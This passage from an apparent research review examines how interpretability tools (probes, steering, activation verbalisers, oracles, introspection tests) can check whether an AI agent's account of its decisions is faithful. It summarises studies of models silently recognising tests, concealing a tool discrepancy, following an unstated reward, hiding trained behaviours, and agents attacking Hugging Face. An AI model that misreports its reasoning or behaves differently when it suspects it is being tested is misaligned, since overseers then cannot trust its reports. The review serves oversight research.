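To test whether any such signal affected the outcome, the researchers steered Llama on four of the constraint pairs. Without steering, it followed the system constraint in 13.2% of coherent responses. They excluded incoherent responses because one setting appeared to raise compliance to 27.6% even though 98.3% of its outputs were repetitive loops.

The successful method was to train a probe on each of the four pairs, average the four directions, and add the result to the activations at layer 12, which raised compliance to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised compliance to only 15.6% and also produced refusals and repetition.

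The best separator comes from the formula

$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for the two outcomes and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary within each outcome. The formula favours dimensions that differ reliably between outcomes, even if they differ only slightly. An invented model with two independent dimensions shows how this can go wrong:

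| | Dimension A, which drives the answer | Dimension B, which doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 2 | 0.2 |
| Variance within each outcome | 4 | 0.01 |
| Weight in the separating direction | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 |

Dimension B separates the outcomes better because its averages are two standard deviations apart, compared with one for A. The probe therefore puts nearly all its weight on B. A step of length 7 along the probe's direction moves A by only about 0.17, less than a tenth of the gap between A's averages, so the answer hardly changes. It isn't known whether this happened in Llama, but the example shows that a probe can predict the outcome very well even when a step along its direction has little effect on the answer.

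The increase to 53.0% has its own weaknesses. Two of the eight arrangements of the four pairs hardly responded to steering. The program that checked for the present tense mainly looked for an absence of past-tense verbs. It therefore gave credit to a steered answer about saving money that was in the future tense and told the user that nothing would help. The steering evidence also comes from only one model.

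A probe might separate the storage agent's archiving runs from its deleting runs just by detecting the permission error. It would be highly accurate but provide no information about the retention policy.

### Conflicts between roles and between values

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tried to measure the instructions' opposing effects directly, also in Llama-3.1-8B. The method splits the score of the answer's first token into what attention contributed from each instruction. Zeng counts a conflict as detected if one instruction raises the score and the other lowers it. This happened in 25.61% of the prompts where system and user disagreed, and 16.42% of those where a majority view opposed a minority view.

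All of these prompts contained contradictory instructions, so the method missed most of the conflicts. One likely reason is that it uses only the first token, and an answer of at least ten sentences can easily begin with the same word as an answer of fewer than five.

Zeng's probes did better at predicting which instruction would win. Their AUROC was above 0.89, where AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The probes for system–user conflicts pointed in a very different direction from those for conflicts between social authorities, which is further evidence against a single conflict signal.

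Zeng then used a vector to try to steer the model towards obeying the system. The test question asked for the capital of China, with one instruction requiring fewer than 5 words and the other more than 30. Steering shortened the answer whether the instruction to be brief came from the system or the user. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following in general, but a vector that only shortens answers would have produced the same result. In one of the two arrangements, random vectors also shortened the answer.

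The storage agent's conflict is also one between values, since cutting costs serves the user and keeping the files protects the company. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, examined conflicts between ten values. One request asks how to remove a wasp nest without a professional, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Their method computes a "potential" $P$ for each value from the activations, and the priority margin is the difference between two potentials:

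$$m_{ij} = P_i - P_j$$

A positive margin predicts that the response will favour value $i$. In the simplest version, each value's potential is the model's position $z$ along one shared axis multiplied by a fixed loading for that value. If $z$ is 1.5 and the loadings are 0.6 for harmlessness and −0.2 for helpfulness, the margin is 1.5 × (0.6 − (−0.2)) = 1.2 in favour of harmlessness.

Che and Wu fitted the margin to examples of the conflict in question, then read it at the end of the prompt in three Qwen models to predict whether the response would break the stated priority. Average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that counted the words in the prompt. The readings also carried over to requests that stated no priority, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for the text classifier. Steering one model in opposite directions changed its trade-offs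 by an average of 42.8 points on a judge's scale. Random directions averaged 3.2 points, though some had large effects.

This is better evidence of transfer than the formatting studies offer, but the margin only measures which value has more influence, so it can't show that the two conflict. A margin near zero could mean that both values have a strong influence or that neither does. The user also has to specify which two values to compare. The method was weaker when both values were protective, as with privacy and honesty, than when one of them was helpfulness or autonomy.

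### Computing 24 and writing 48

Clearer evidence of two competing pulls comes from a frontier model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning during training swung back and forth between two answers. In the card's example, the model correctly worked out the area of a triangle as 24 but kept stating it as 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later blamed a demon. It finally recalculated, got 24, and gave 48 as its answer.

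According to Anthropic, this often happened on problems where training had rewarded a wrong answer, as it had here with 48. The researchers built an attribution graph, a map of the internal features that contributed to an output. They used it to trace the answer "48" back to a feature for saying 48 that was active while the model read the problem. A tool that puts activations into words described a token in the problem as part of a classic geometry question whose standard answer is 48.

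The pull towards 48 was therefore present before the model had written any reasoning. The evidence for the pull towards 24 is the written calculation. The card doesn't report an experiment that suppressed the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then answer 24, so the causal claim rests on the attribution graph and the known training error.

Anthropic also found that a feature associated with panic was active during these episodes. It would make a poor trace of conflict, because it was also active in many other long stretches of reasoning where the model expressed no distress. A frustration feature was active in some of the episodes, but also when the model was merely stuck on a difficult integral.

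The model was right that something kept overriding its calculation, but its explanations were wrong. Nothing in the problem or in its reasoning revealed the faulty reward. A learned policy against deleting data could mislead the storage agent in the same way. Anthropic didn't see this kind of distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

### Testing a suspected conflict trace

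Most published probe results come from single-turn formatting conflicts in small models, not from long agent runs. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings extend to safety-critical conflicts. In research on agents, *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains a probe at each step of an agent's run to distinguish success from failure, and a later Anthropic system card has a section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions. But no tested conflict probe is ready to use on the storage agent. An investigator would have to build one for the case, and it would then have to pass several controls.

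**Matched cases.** The investigator needs versions of the decision that differ only in whether the goal and the policy collide. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) builds this comparison into its probe, which has to choose between three types of conflict and "no conflict". For the storage agent, the investigator can keep or remove the policy, and edit the records so that batch 2 does or doesn't contain retained files. The permission error stays in every version. Suppose the average probe readings are:

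| | Batch 2 has retained files | Batch 2 has none |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in prompt | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Policy removed | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The conflict exists only in the top left cell. The part of the reading that depends on having both the policy and the retained files is

$$(0.82 - 0.35) - (0.30 - 0.28) = 0.45$$

A probe that detected only the policy might read 0.80 and 0.78 in the top row and 0.12 and 0.10 in the bottom row. Its score would be (0.80 − 0.78) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0, even though it reads high in the conflict case. A further version should remove the cost target, so that the agent has no such goal for the policy to conflict with.

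**Surface features and new wording.** These versions necessarily differ in wording, so a probe could pass by detecting an edited phrase. The investigator should write each version in many ways, train the probe on some wordings and test it on others. A probe trained on "files under retention" should also work on "records we have to keep until 2031". Xu and colleagues' probes did not handle this kind of change well.

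The investigator should also check whether the activations predict the agent's choice better than a classifier that uses only the text, including combinations of textual features. This comparison needs many different situations, because re-runs from identical text have the same activations, apart from rounding differences, until their sampled tokens differ. A probe applied before that point can predict how often the agent will archive, but not in which runs.

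A conflict trace has to come before the course change, which may happen well before the archive command. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to find a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the model also announced its choice in writing, the preference had settled before the announcement in 99.87% of cases, by a median of 523 tokens. The median lead is more informative than the percentage, because a model that has just announced a move will usually choose it when forced.

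A decision can form even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a direction in the activations of two small models to predict whether they would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90, before the models had written any reasoning. Steering along that direction changed the decision, and the models often rationalised the change in their reasoning. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only tool set the volume. The unsteered model said it couldn't play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100 and justified this in its reasoning.

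Models don't always commit to a decision early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model decides whether to intervene or hold back. For most of the model's reasoning, probes predicted its decision little better than a text classifier did, but by the end they predicted it very well. When the same model answered without reasoning, probes could read the decision from the start.

The storage investigator should therefore use forced choices to estimate when the agent settled on archiving, and look for a trace of the conflict before that point. A signal that gets stronger between the permission error and that point would support the agent's account. A signal that was just as strong before the attempt to delete batch 1 wouldn't explain why the agent treated the two batches differently. A signal that appears only while the agent is writing its report would support the view that the model reconstructed the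 conflict from the transcript when it needed an explanation.

Two mistakes could produce that last pattern falsely. The report contains the word "conflicted", so any reading taken after that word may only reflect the word itself. The probe may also work at the end of a run but fail earlier, since the probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues transferred badly between positions. Before concluding there was no earlier signal, the investigator should show that the probe can detect a planted conflict at the earlier position.

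**Intervention.** Finally, the investigator weakens the suspected trace and counts how often the agent still archives. The edit has to target the conflict, not the action. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering from one tool's direction towards another's switched the call in 56% to 78% of tool pairs. Steering the storage agent from "archive" towards "delete" might well work, but it would show only that the action can be steered, not what caused the original choice.

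Going by the invented re-runs, in runs with a permission error, removing the conflict's influence should lower the archiving rate only from 82% to about 76%. If steering lowers it to 30%, the edit has probably disrupted something else, such as the response to the error or a learned reluctance to delete. The trace would be easier to test in runs where the delete command succeeds, because weakening a trace that carries the policy's influence should lower the archiving rate there from 24% towards 6%.

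Random directions of the same strength and directions from unrelated decisions should both have little effect. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried the second kind and changed no decisions. The investigator should also discard incoherent outputs and check that the edit makes little difference in the matched cases without a conflict.

The essay *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* proposes similar tests for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One would check whether the strength of an internal signal about authorisation predicts which agents stop. Another would change the signal to see whether the agents become more or less likely to act without authorisation.

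### When the probe finds nothing

A null result may only mean that the investigator looked in the wrong layer or at the wrong token, or that the model represents the conflict in a form a simple classifier can't detect. If the provider withheld part of the reasoning, the replay may not have recovered the right state.

How much a null result should count depends on how well the probe detects known conflicts of the same kind. Suppose the investigator thinks a conflict is as likely as not. The probe detects a share $s$ of real conflicts and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of cases without one. After a negative reading, the probability that there was a conflict is

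$$P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1 - s}{(1 - s) + (1 - f)}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a negative reading lowers the probability from 50% to 10%. With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, the probability falls only to 40%. If a probe performs at chance on a new type of conflict, its reading leaves the probability at 50%.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Okcu and colleagues found that replacing the agent's reasoning with text from another decision redirected its moves. Editing the activations had only a limited effect, even though probes could read task information from them well. The edits may have missed the part of the model's state that affected its moves, or the model may have recovered the information from its written reasoning.

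There may also have been no conflict to find, even if the policy did stop the agent. Botvinick and colleagues note that tasks people find difficult at first become more automatic with practice and need less control. A model with enough training against deleting retained data might likewise archive the data straight away, with no competing pull towards deletion. Removing the policy from the prompt could still change what the model does. In that case, the agent would be right that the policy changed its course but wrong that it had experienced a conflict.

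## Translating internal states into words and comparing them with the report

A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, so a probe for the retention conflict can't reveal that the storage agent switched because archiving looked cheaper, or because it suspected that the task was a test. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, and an investigator can compare those descriptions with the agent's own account. The tools are language models, so their descriptions need checking too.

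### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that learns to describe activations without anyone labelling them. Its two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and take the activation vector at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
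2. The verbaliser receives this vector in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original vector.

Training rewards the verbaliser for passages that let the reconstructor get close to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

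Here $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the mean squared error were 0.15 and the mean squared distance from the average were 0.5, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a piece of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stopped. This training made the output readable, but it also taught the verbaliser to write plausible accounts of a model's thoughts. The researchers acknowledge that it introduced unknown biases.

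A passage can score well without being true, and some passages are false. When given text about Korean historical records, one verbaliser generated a false statement that the text cited a particular chronicle.

One of the paper's cases resembles the storage agent's. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing an early "ends in 91" feature that outcompeted the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive.

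### Testing for an unspoken suspicion

In one run of a blackmail test similar to the one in *Thought Branches*, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But the verbaliser's account of the model's activations included the line "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious of being tested and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they used the descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses. If a grading model found suspicion of a test in any of them, they counted the model as suspicious in that transcript.

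| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | More than 5% of transcripts suspicious in 10 of 16 tests, compared with 2 of 50 real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Suspicion rose and fell as predicted in all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests | Suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, with several differences within the noise |

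In seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. The results all agree, which is encouraging, but each has another possible explanation. Test prompts look like tests and the rewritten ones don't, so the verbaliser may have been describing the prompt rather than the model's belief. The researchers applied the steering at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may have described the vector they added.

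The researchers claim only that the readings move in the right direction, and warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens taken from a long response mostly missed the relevant passage.

Reading many tokens makes a false mention more likely. If a verbaliser wrongly mentions a conflict at 1% of tokens, the chance of at least one false mention in 50 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. An investigator who finds one mention of a retention conflict in the storage run should therefore count mentions in matched runs without a conflict before treating it as evidence.

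### Activation oracles

A natural language autoencoder may never mention the subject an investigator cares about. An activation oracle accepts a question along with the activations, such as "Does the assistant think it may delete these files?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. The software adds each activation to a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt:

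$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The vector $v$ comes from the model under study, and $h$ is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder. Rescaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so the oracle can handle activations of different sizes.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. In some, they had to answer questions about a system prompt they couldn't see. In others, they had to answer yes/no questions about a text or identify the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The word didn't appear in the prompt. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining a model's internals. The oracle wasn't trained to express doubt, so it often answered confidently when it was wrong.

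*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of why a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning, which is close to the storage investigator's question. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the last token, and 2.10 when it read the last 50. A score of 2.10 is still poor, though it is higher than the same kind of model scored when given the full text and asked the question.

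The oracles also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle's yes/no answers were right only half the time, but its relative scores for "yes" and "no" separated the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. An investigator should therefore compare those scores across matched cases instead of accepting a single answer. The question can also suggest an explanation. An oracle asked "Did the goal conflict with the policy?" can guess a plausible answer from the wording, whereas an autoencoder gets no such cue.

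### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour, without reading the model's activations from outside. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, into hundreds of copies of a model. They then trained one adapter to make each copy describe the behaviour it had learned. Anyone can attach the finished adapter to a new copy and ask that copy about its own behaviour.

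On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour, an investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best tool that reads internal states reached 44%. The agent could make ten guesses per model, which inflates these figures.

| Tool | What it receives | What it learns from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
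| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | Reconstructing the activation | Whatever helps to identify that activation |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | Questions with known answers, and nearby text | The property in the question |
| Introspection adapter | A question to the altered model | Copies with known behaviours | Lasting habits |

For the storage agent, an adapter might reveal a learned reluctance to delete data, but it couldn't show whether that reluctance influenced the agent's choice to archive batch 2.

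The reluctance would probably also be hard to find, because the agent's model would have had it before anyone trained the adapter. In tests of two behaviours by Shenoy and colleagues, the adapter correctly described them in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had added them later, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them. Adapters also tend to attribute behaviours from their training examples to models that don't have them. In one comparison, two models that concealed their abilities said they did something of the kind in 33.0% of answers, but models that didn't conceal them also said so in 15.8%. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that the model is concealing its abilities.

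### Comparing an explanation with hidden states

NeuroFaith, by contrast, starts with the model's explanation. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, extract the concepts that an explanation cites and look for each one in the hidden states (the activations) that led to the answer. The score is the share of cited concepts that pass the test:

$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[I(c_i) > 0]$$

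Here $p$ is the number of concepts, and $I(c_i)$ is positive if concept $c_i$ passes.

Their first task uses two-step questions, such as naming the home country of the person who directed the film *Persona*. If the model answers "Sweden" and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, the researchers look for the concept of Bergman in the early layers, at the last token of the film's name. They use Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a new prompt and has a model continue the text. They count the explanation as faithful if Bergman appears at least once in the resulting text.

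| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful when correct | Faithful when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

Even when the answer was right, 31% to 52% of the explanations named a step that the decoder couldn't find. The models may have gone straight from the film to the country without identifying the director, or Patchscopes may have failed to detect that step.

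The second task tests whether the concepts affect the answer. The models sorted news articles and legal texts into categories and explained their choices. For each concept in an explanation, the researchers subtracted its direction from the activations in increasing amounts and measured how the probability of the original answer changed. If the concept supported the answer, the probability should fall as they remove it. The formula in the paper counts rising probabilities, so I assume the sign is reversed somewhere. For correct answers, faithfulness ranged from 54.6% to 96.0% on news and from 53.0% to 94.8% on legal texts. Larger models weren't consistently better. For example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored 96.0% on news, while the 27-billion-parameter one scored 74.0%.

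What an explanation leaves out doesn't affect its score. The storage agent's sentence cites the cost target and the retention policy. If both had even a small effect, the sentence would score a perfect 1, despite omitting the permission error, which had the largest effect in the invented re-runs.

### Reading the storage agent's states

After replaying the storage run, the investigator has to choose which tokens to describe. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 100,000-token run would mean generating 50 million. Using the log, the investigator narrows the choice to the tokens just before the first delete command, those in the error message, and those between the error and the archive command.

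The choice of layer also matters. When Anthropic's researchers studied a model with a hidden objective, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions of the objective, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described only particular habits that resulted from it. The best single layer for Bauer and colleagues' oracles was 62% of the way through the model, though using five neighbouring layers worked slightly better. In an 80-layer model, the investigator could start with one layer just before layer 40 and another around layer 50, but would need a separate autoencoder for each.

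Suppose the decoder produces one of these invented descriptions just before the archive command:

| Decoded description | Comparison with the agent's report |
|---|---|
| "Can't free this space without removing files that must be kept" | Agrees |
| "Command failed, find another way to free space" | Doesn't match, and suggests that the error caused the switch |
| "Irreversible action, be careful" | Partial match, and suggests a learned caution about deletion |
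| "Storage costs, retention policy, old volumes" | Uninformative, because these topics are in the prompt |

The first description would support the agent's claim that it represented the conflict, especially if that description didn't appear before the agent tried to delete batch 1. The investigator could check whether the conflict affected the decision by weakening the corresponding direction and re-running the choice, as in NeuroFaith's second task. Neither the second description nor a probe that finds nothing would refute the agent's claim.

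### When the decoder supplies the story

Even the first description might not reflect the agent's state. A decoder can pick up traces of the prompt's wording in the activations and infer that the goal and the policy conflict, even if the agent never did.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave decoders factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model that saw only the original text got 64% right, the same as a trained decoder that read activations.

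The researchers then trained a model on biographies of people who don't exist and tried to decode from its activations what it had learned. The decoder named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when the country suited the name, but only 3% of the time after they had shuffled the countries, so it had mostly been guessing from the names. When they invented every attribute as well, it scored zero. In the reverse test, only the decoder had learned the invented facts. It still gave the right favourite food in 45% of cases, though it can't have got that information from the model's activations.

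Activation oracles did somewhat better on a similar test with shuffled facts. Karvonen and colleagues report about 14% accuracy on open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Oracles can therefore recover some facts that appear only in a model's weights, but most of their answers were wrong. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be proved wrong and many apparent successes come from paraphrasing nearby text.

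This also weakens NeuroFaith's first result. Patchscopes might recover only "Persona" from an activation and supply "Ingmar Bergman" from its own knowledge, which would make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. The second task avoids this problem because it doesn't use a decoder to read the activations.

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true either. Suppose a verbaliser writes "the agent feels guilty" whenever it receives a certain vector, and the reconstructor learns to return that vector. The score could be perfect even if the agent felt no guilt. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system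 whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

### Checking the decoder

The easiest check is to give another model the transcript up to the chosen token, without the activations, and ask it the same question. If that model describes the same conflict, the decoder may have inferred the conflict from the text. The investigator can then run the decoder on the matched case where batch 2 has no retained files. If the decoder still describes a conflict, it is responding to the policy's wording.

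Researchers can also build cases where they know what the activations contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this with a story and a marketplace, both made by filling slots in a template. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the decoder into two models. One reconstructs text from an activation, and the other answers questions about that text. A person can inspect the reconstructed text, which makes made-up details easier to catch. But the storage investigator already has the agent's text, so the method would help only if the reconstruction contained something the agent had worked out but not written down.

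Repeated sampling catches some errors. In a version of the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the prompt leads the oracle to the same wrong answer every time, as it might with the retention policy.

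Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and to general themes over specific details, because both were more often true in their tests. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. To check whether the descriptions contained hidden codes, they shuffled, paraphrased and translated them. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words.

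Comparing different kinds of tool is more useful, as with the attribution graph in the 491 case. Agreement between an oracle and an autoencoder is weaker evidence, because both may start as copies of the same model and share its assumptions.

The most direct check is to edit the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbaliser's descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave more odd numbers. Adding a random vector instead had less effect.

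This is good evidence because the edit changed the supposed reason without naming the answer. In an earlier experiment with a rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, which might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". However, small changes to the prompt altered the result of the number experiment, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public service.

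The storage investigator could change "these files are under retention" to "the retention period for these files has ended", without mentioning deleting or archiving, and count how often the agent still archives batch 2. A fall in archiving would suggest that the agent's state included something about retention and that this information affected its choice, but it wouldn't show that every part of the decoder's description was right.

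Better training may not solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether autoencoders could reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint had misled a model and catch a silent fabrication. Performance improved early in training, but longer training made it worse on some of these tests. Bazzani and Mossing improved the results by letting the autoencoders read several layers and positions at once, and they also reduced the autoencoders' false claims.

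Anthropic's findings about which claims to trust come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. There is no known correct answer against which to check a statement such as "the agent thinks the policy forbids this". Recurring themes may be as reliable about a model's reasons as about a topic in the text, such as Korean history, but that is still an assumption.

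## Testing whether the model can observe what it reports

Even if every check so far supports the storage agent's explanation, the agent may have guessed correctly from the transcript. To know whether to believe the agent next time, an operator has to find out whether the explanation came from the agent's internal state or from the transcript.

### Four conditions for introspection

In the Anthropic study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection.

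| Condition | What it requires | How the storage agent could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Its internal state registered no conflict |
| Grounding | A different state would have produced a different description | It would have blamed the policy whatever its state |
| Internality | The state affects the description directly, without passing through the model's own output | It wrote about retention in its reasoning and later read that back |
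| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in this state, before or while describing it | Retention was an active topic and simply came out as words |

If a model calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so, its description is accurate but not grounded. The fourth condition, that the model recognise its state before reporting it, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the ordinary words "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The answer is true and caused by the state, but the model didn't recognise the state until it had finished the sentence. Lindsey doesn't claim to demonstrate this condition directly. He instead asks whether the model notices anything unexpected, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by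 itself make the model answer "yes".

Lindsey's third condition rules out inferences from the model's own output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also rules out anything the model could work out from its input. The stricter version is the relevant one for the storage agent because its prompt contains the retention policy.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers don't know for certain what a model's natural states mean, so Lindsey plants a state whose meaning he knows. In this method, which he calls concept injection, he steers the model and asks it about the result.

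1. He records the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same prompt with other words. This leaves a vector for bread.
2. He tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. He then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. In the injection trials, he adds the vector $v$ to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. With strength $\alpha$, the activation $h$ becomes $h' = h + \alpha v$.
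4. A second model grades the answer. To succeed, the first model must coherently claim a detection, name the right concept, and claim the detection before it mentions the concept.

The order in step 4 is meant to satisfy internality, because a model that has already written "bread" could notice the odd word and conclude that someone had tampered with it.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models Lindsey tested claimed to detect one. Other researchers have repeated the test on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, mainly studied Gemma-3-27B.

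| Model | Claimed a detection after an injection | Claimed one without an injection | Also named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | At least 20% | 0 of 100 | About 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | 0 of 30 | Up to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | 0 of 50 | Up to 12.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

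These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the Qwen and Llama figures come from each model's best layer and leave out incoherent answers, while the Gemma figures come from a weaker injection than the one that worked best for the ordinary model. The zeros are also imprecise, since a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 30 trials.

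In his prompt, Lindsey tells the model exactly what to look for, and nobody had done that for the storage agent. When he asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the planted concept.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a claim about motive, because the model has to say whether it intended something it did. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind. Before it can answer, the researcher fills in a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer, then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually say, correctly, that it was an accident.

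Lindsey then repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds the vector for bread to the activations on the sentence before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 becomes significantly less likely to call the word an accident. It may instead accept the word as its own and make up a reason why it came to mind. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the bread example, it offered a reason, seemed to recognise that it was bizarre, and backed down. Lindsey didn't count such retreats as calling the word an accident, so some of the acceptances were half-hearted.

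Lindsey ran the experiment on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. The matching concept had a larger effect than an unrelated one, so the model wasn't just responding to any disturbance. Injecting the matching concept after the forced word, while the model read the question about that word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence to check that the injection hadn't overwritten what it read. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many other Claude models showed a weaker one.

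The visible text was the same with and without the planted concept, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state. That is good evidence that a report about an earlier intention can be grounded in that state. But the model had never intended to say "bread". It seems to have checked whether the word fitted its earlier state, unable to tell that someone else had put the concept there.

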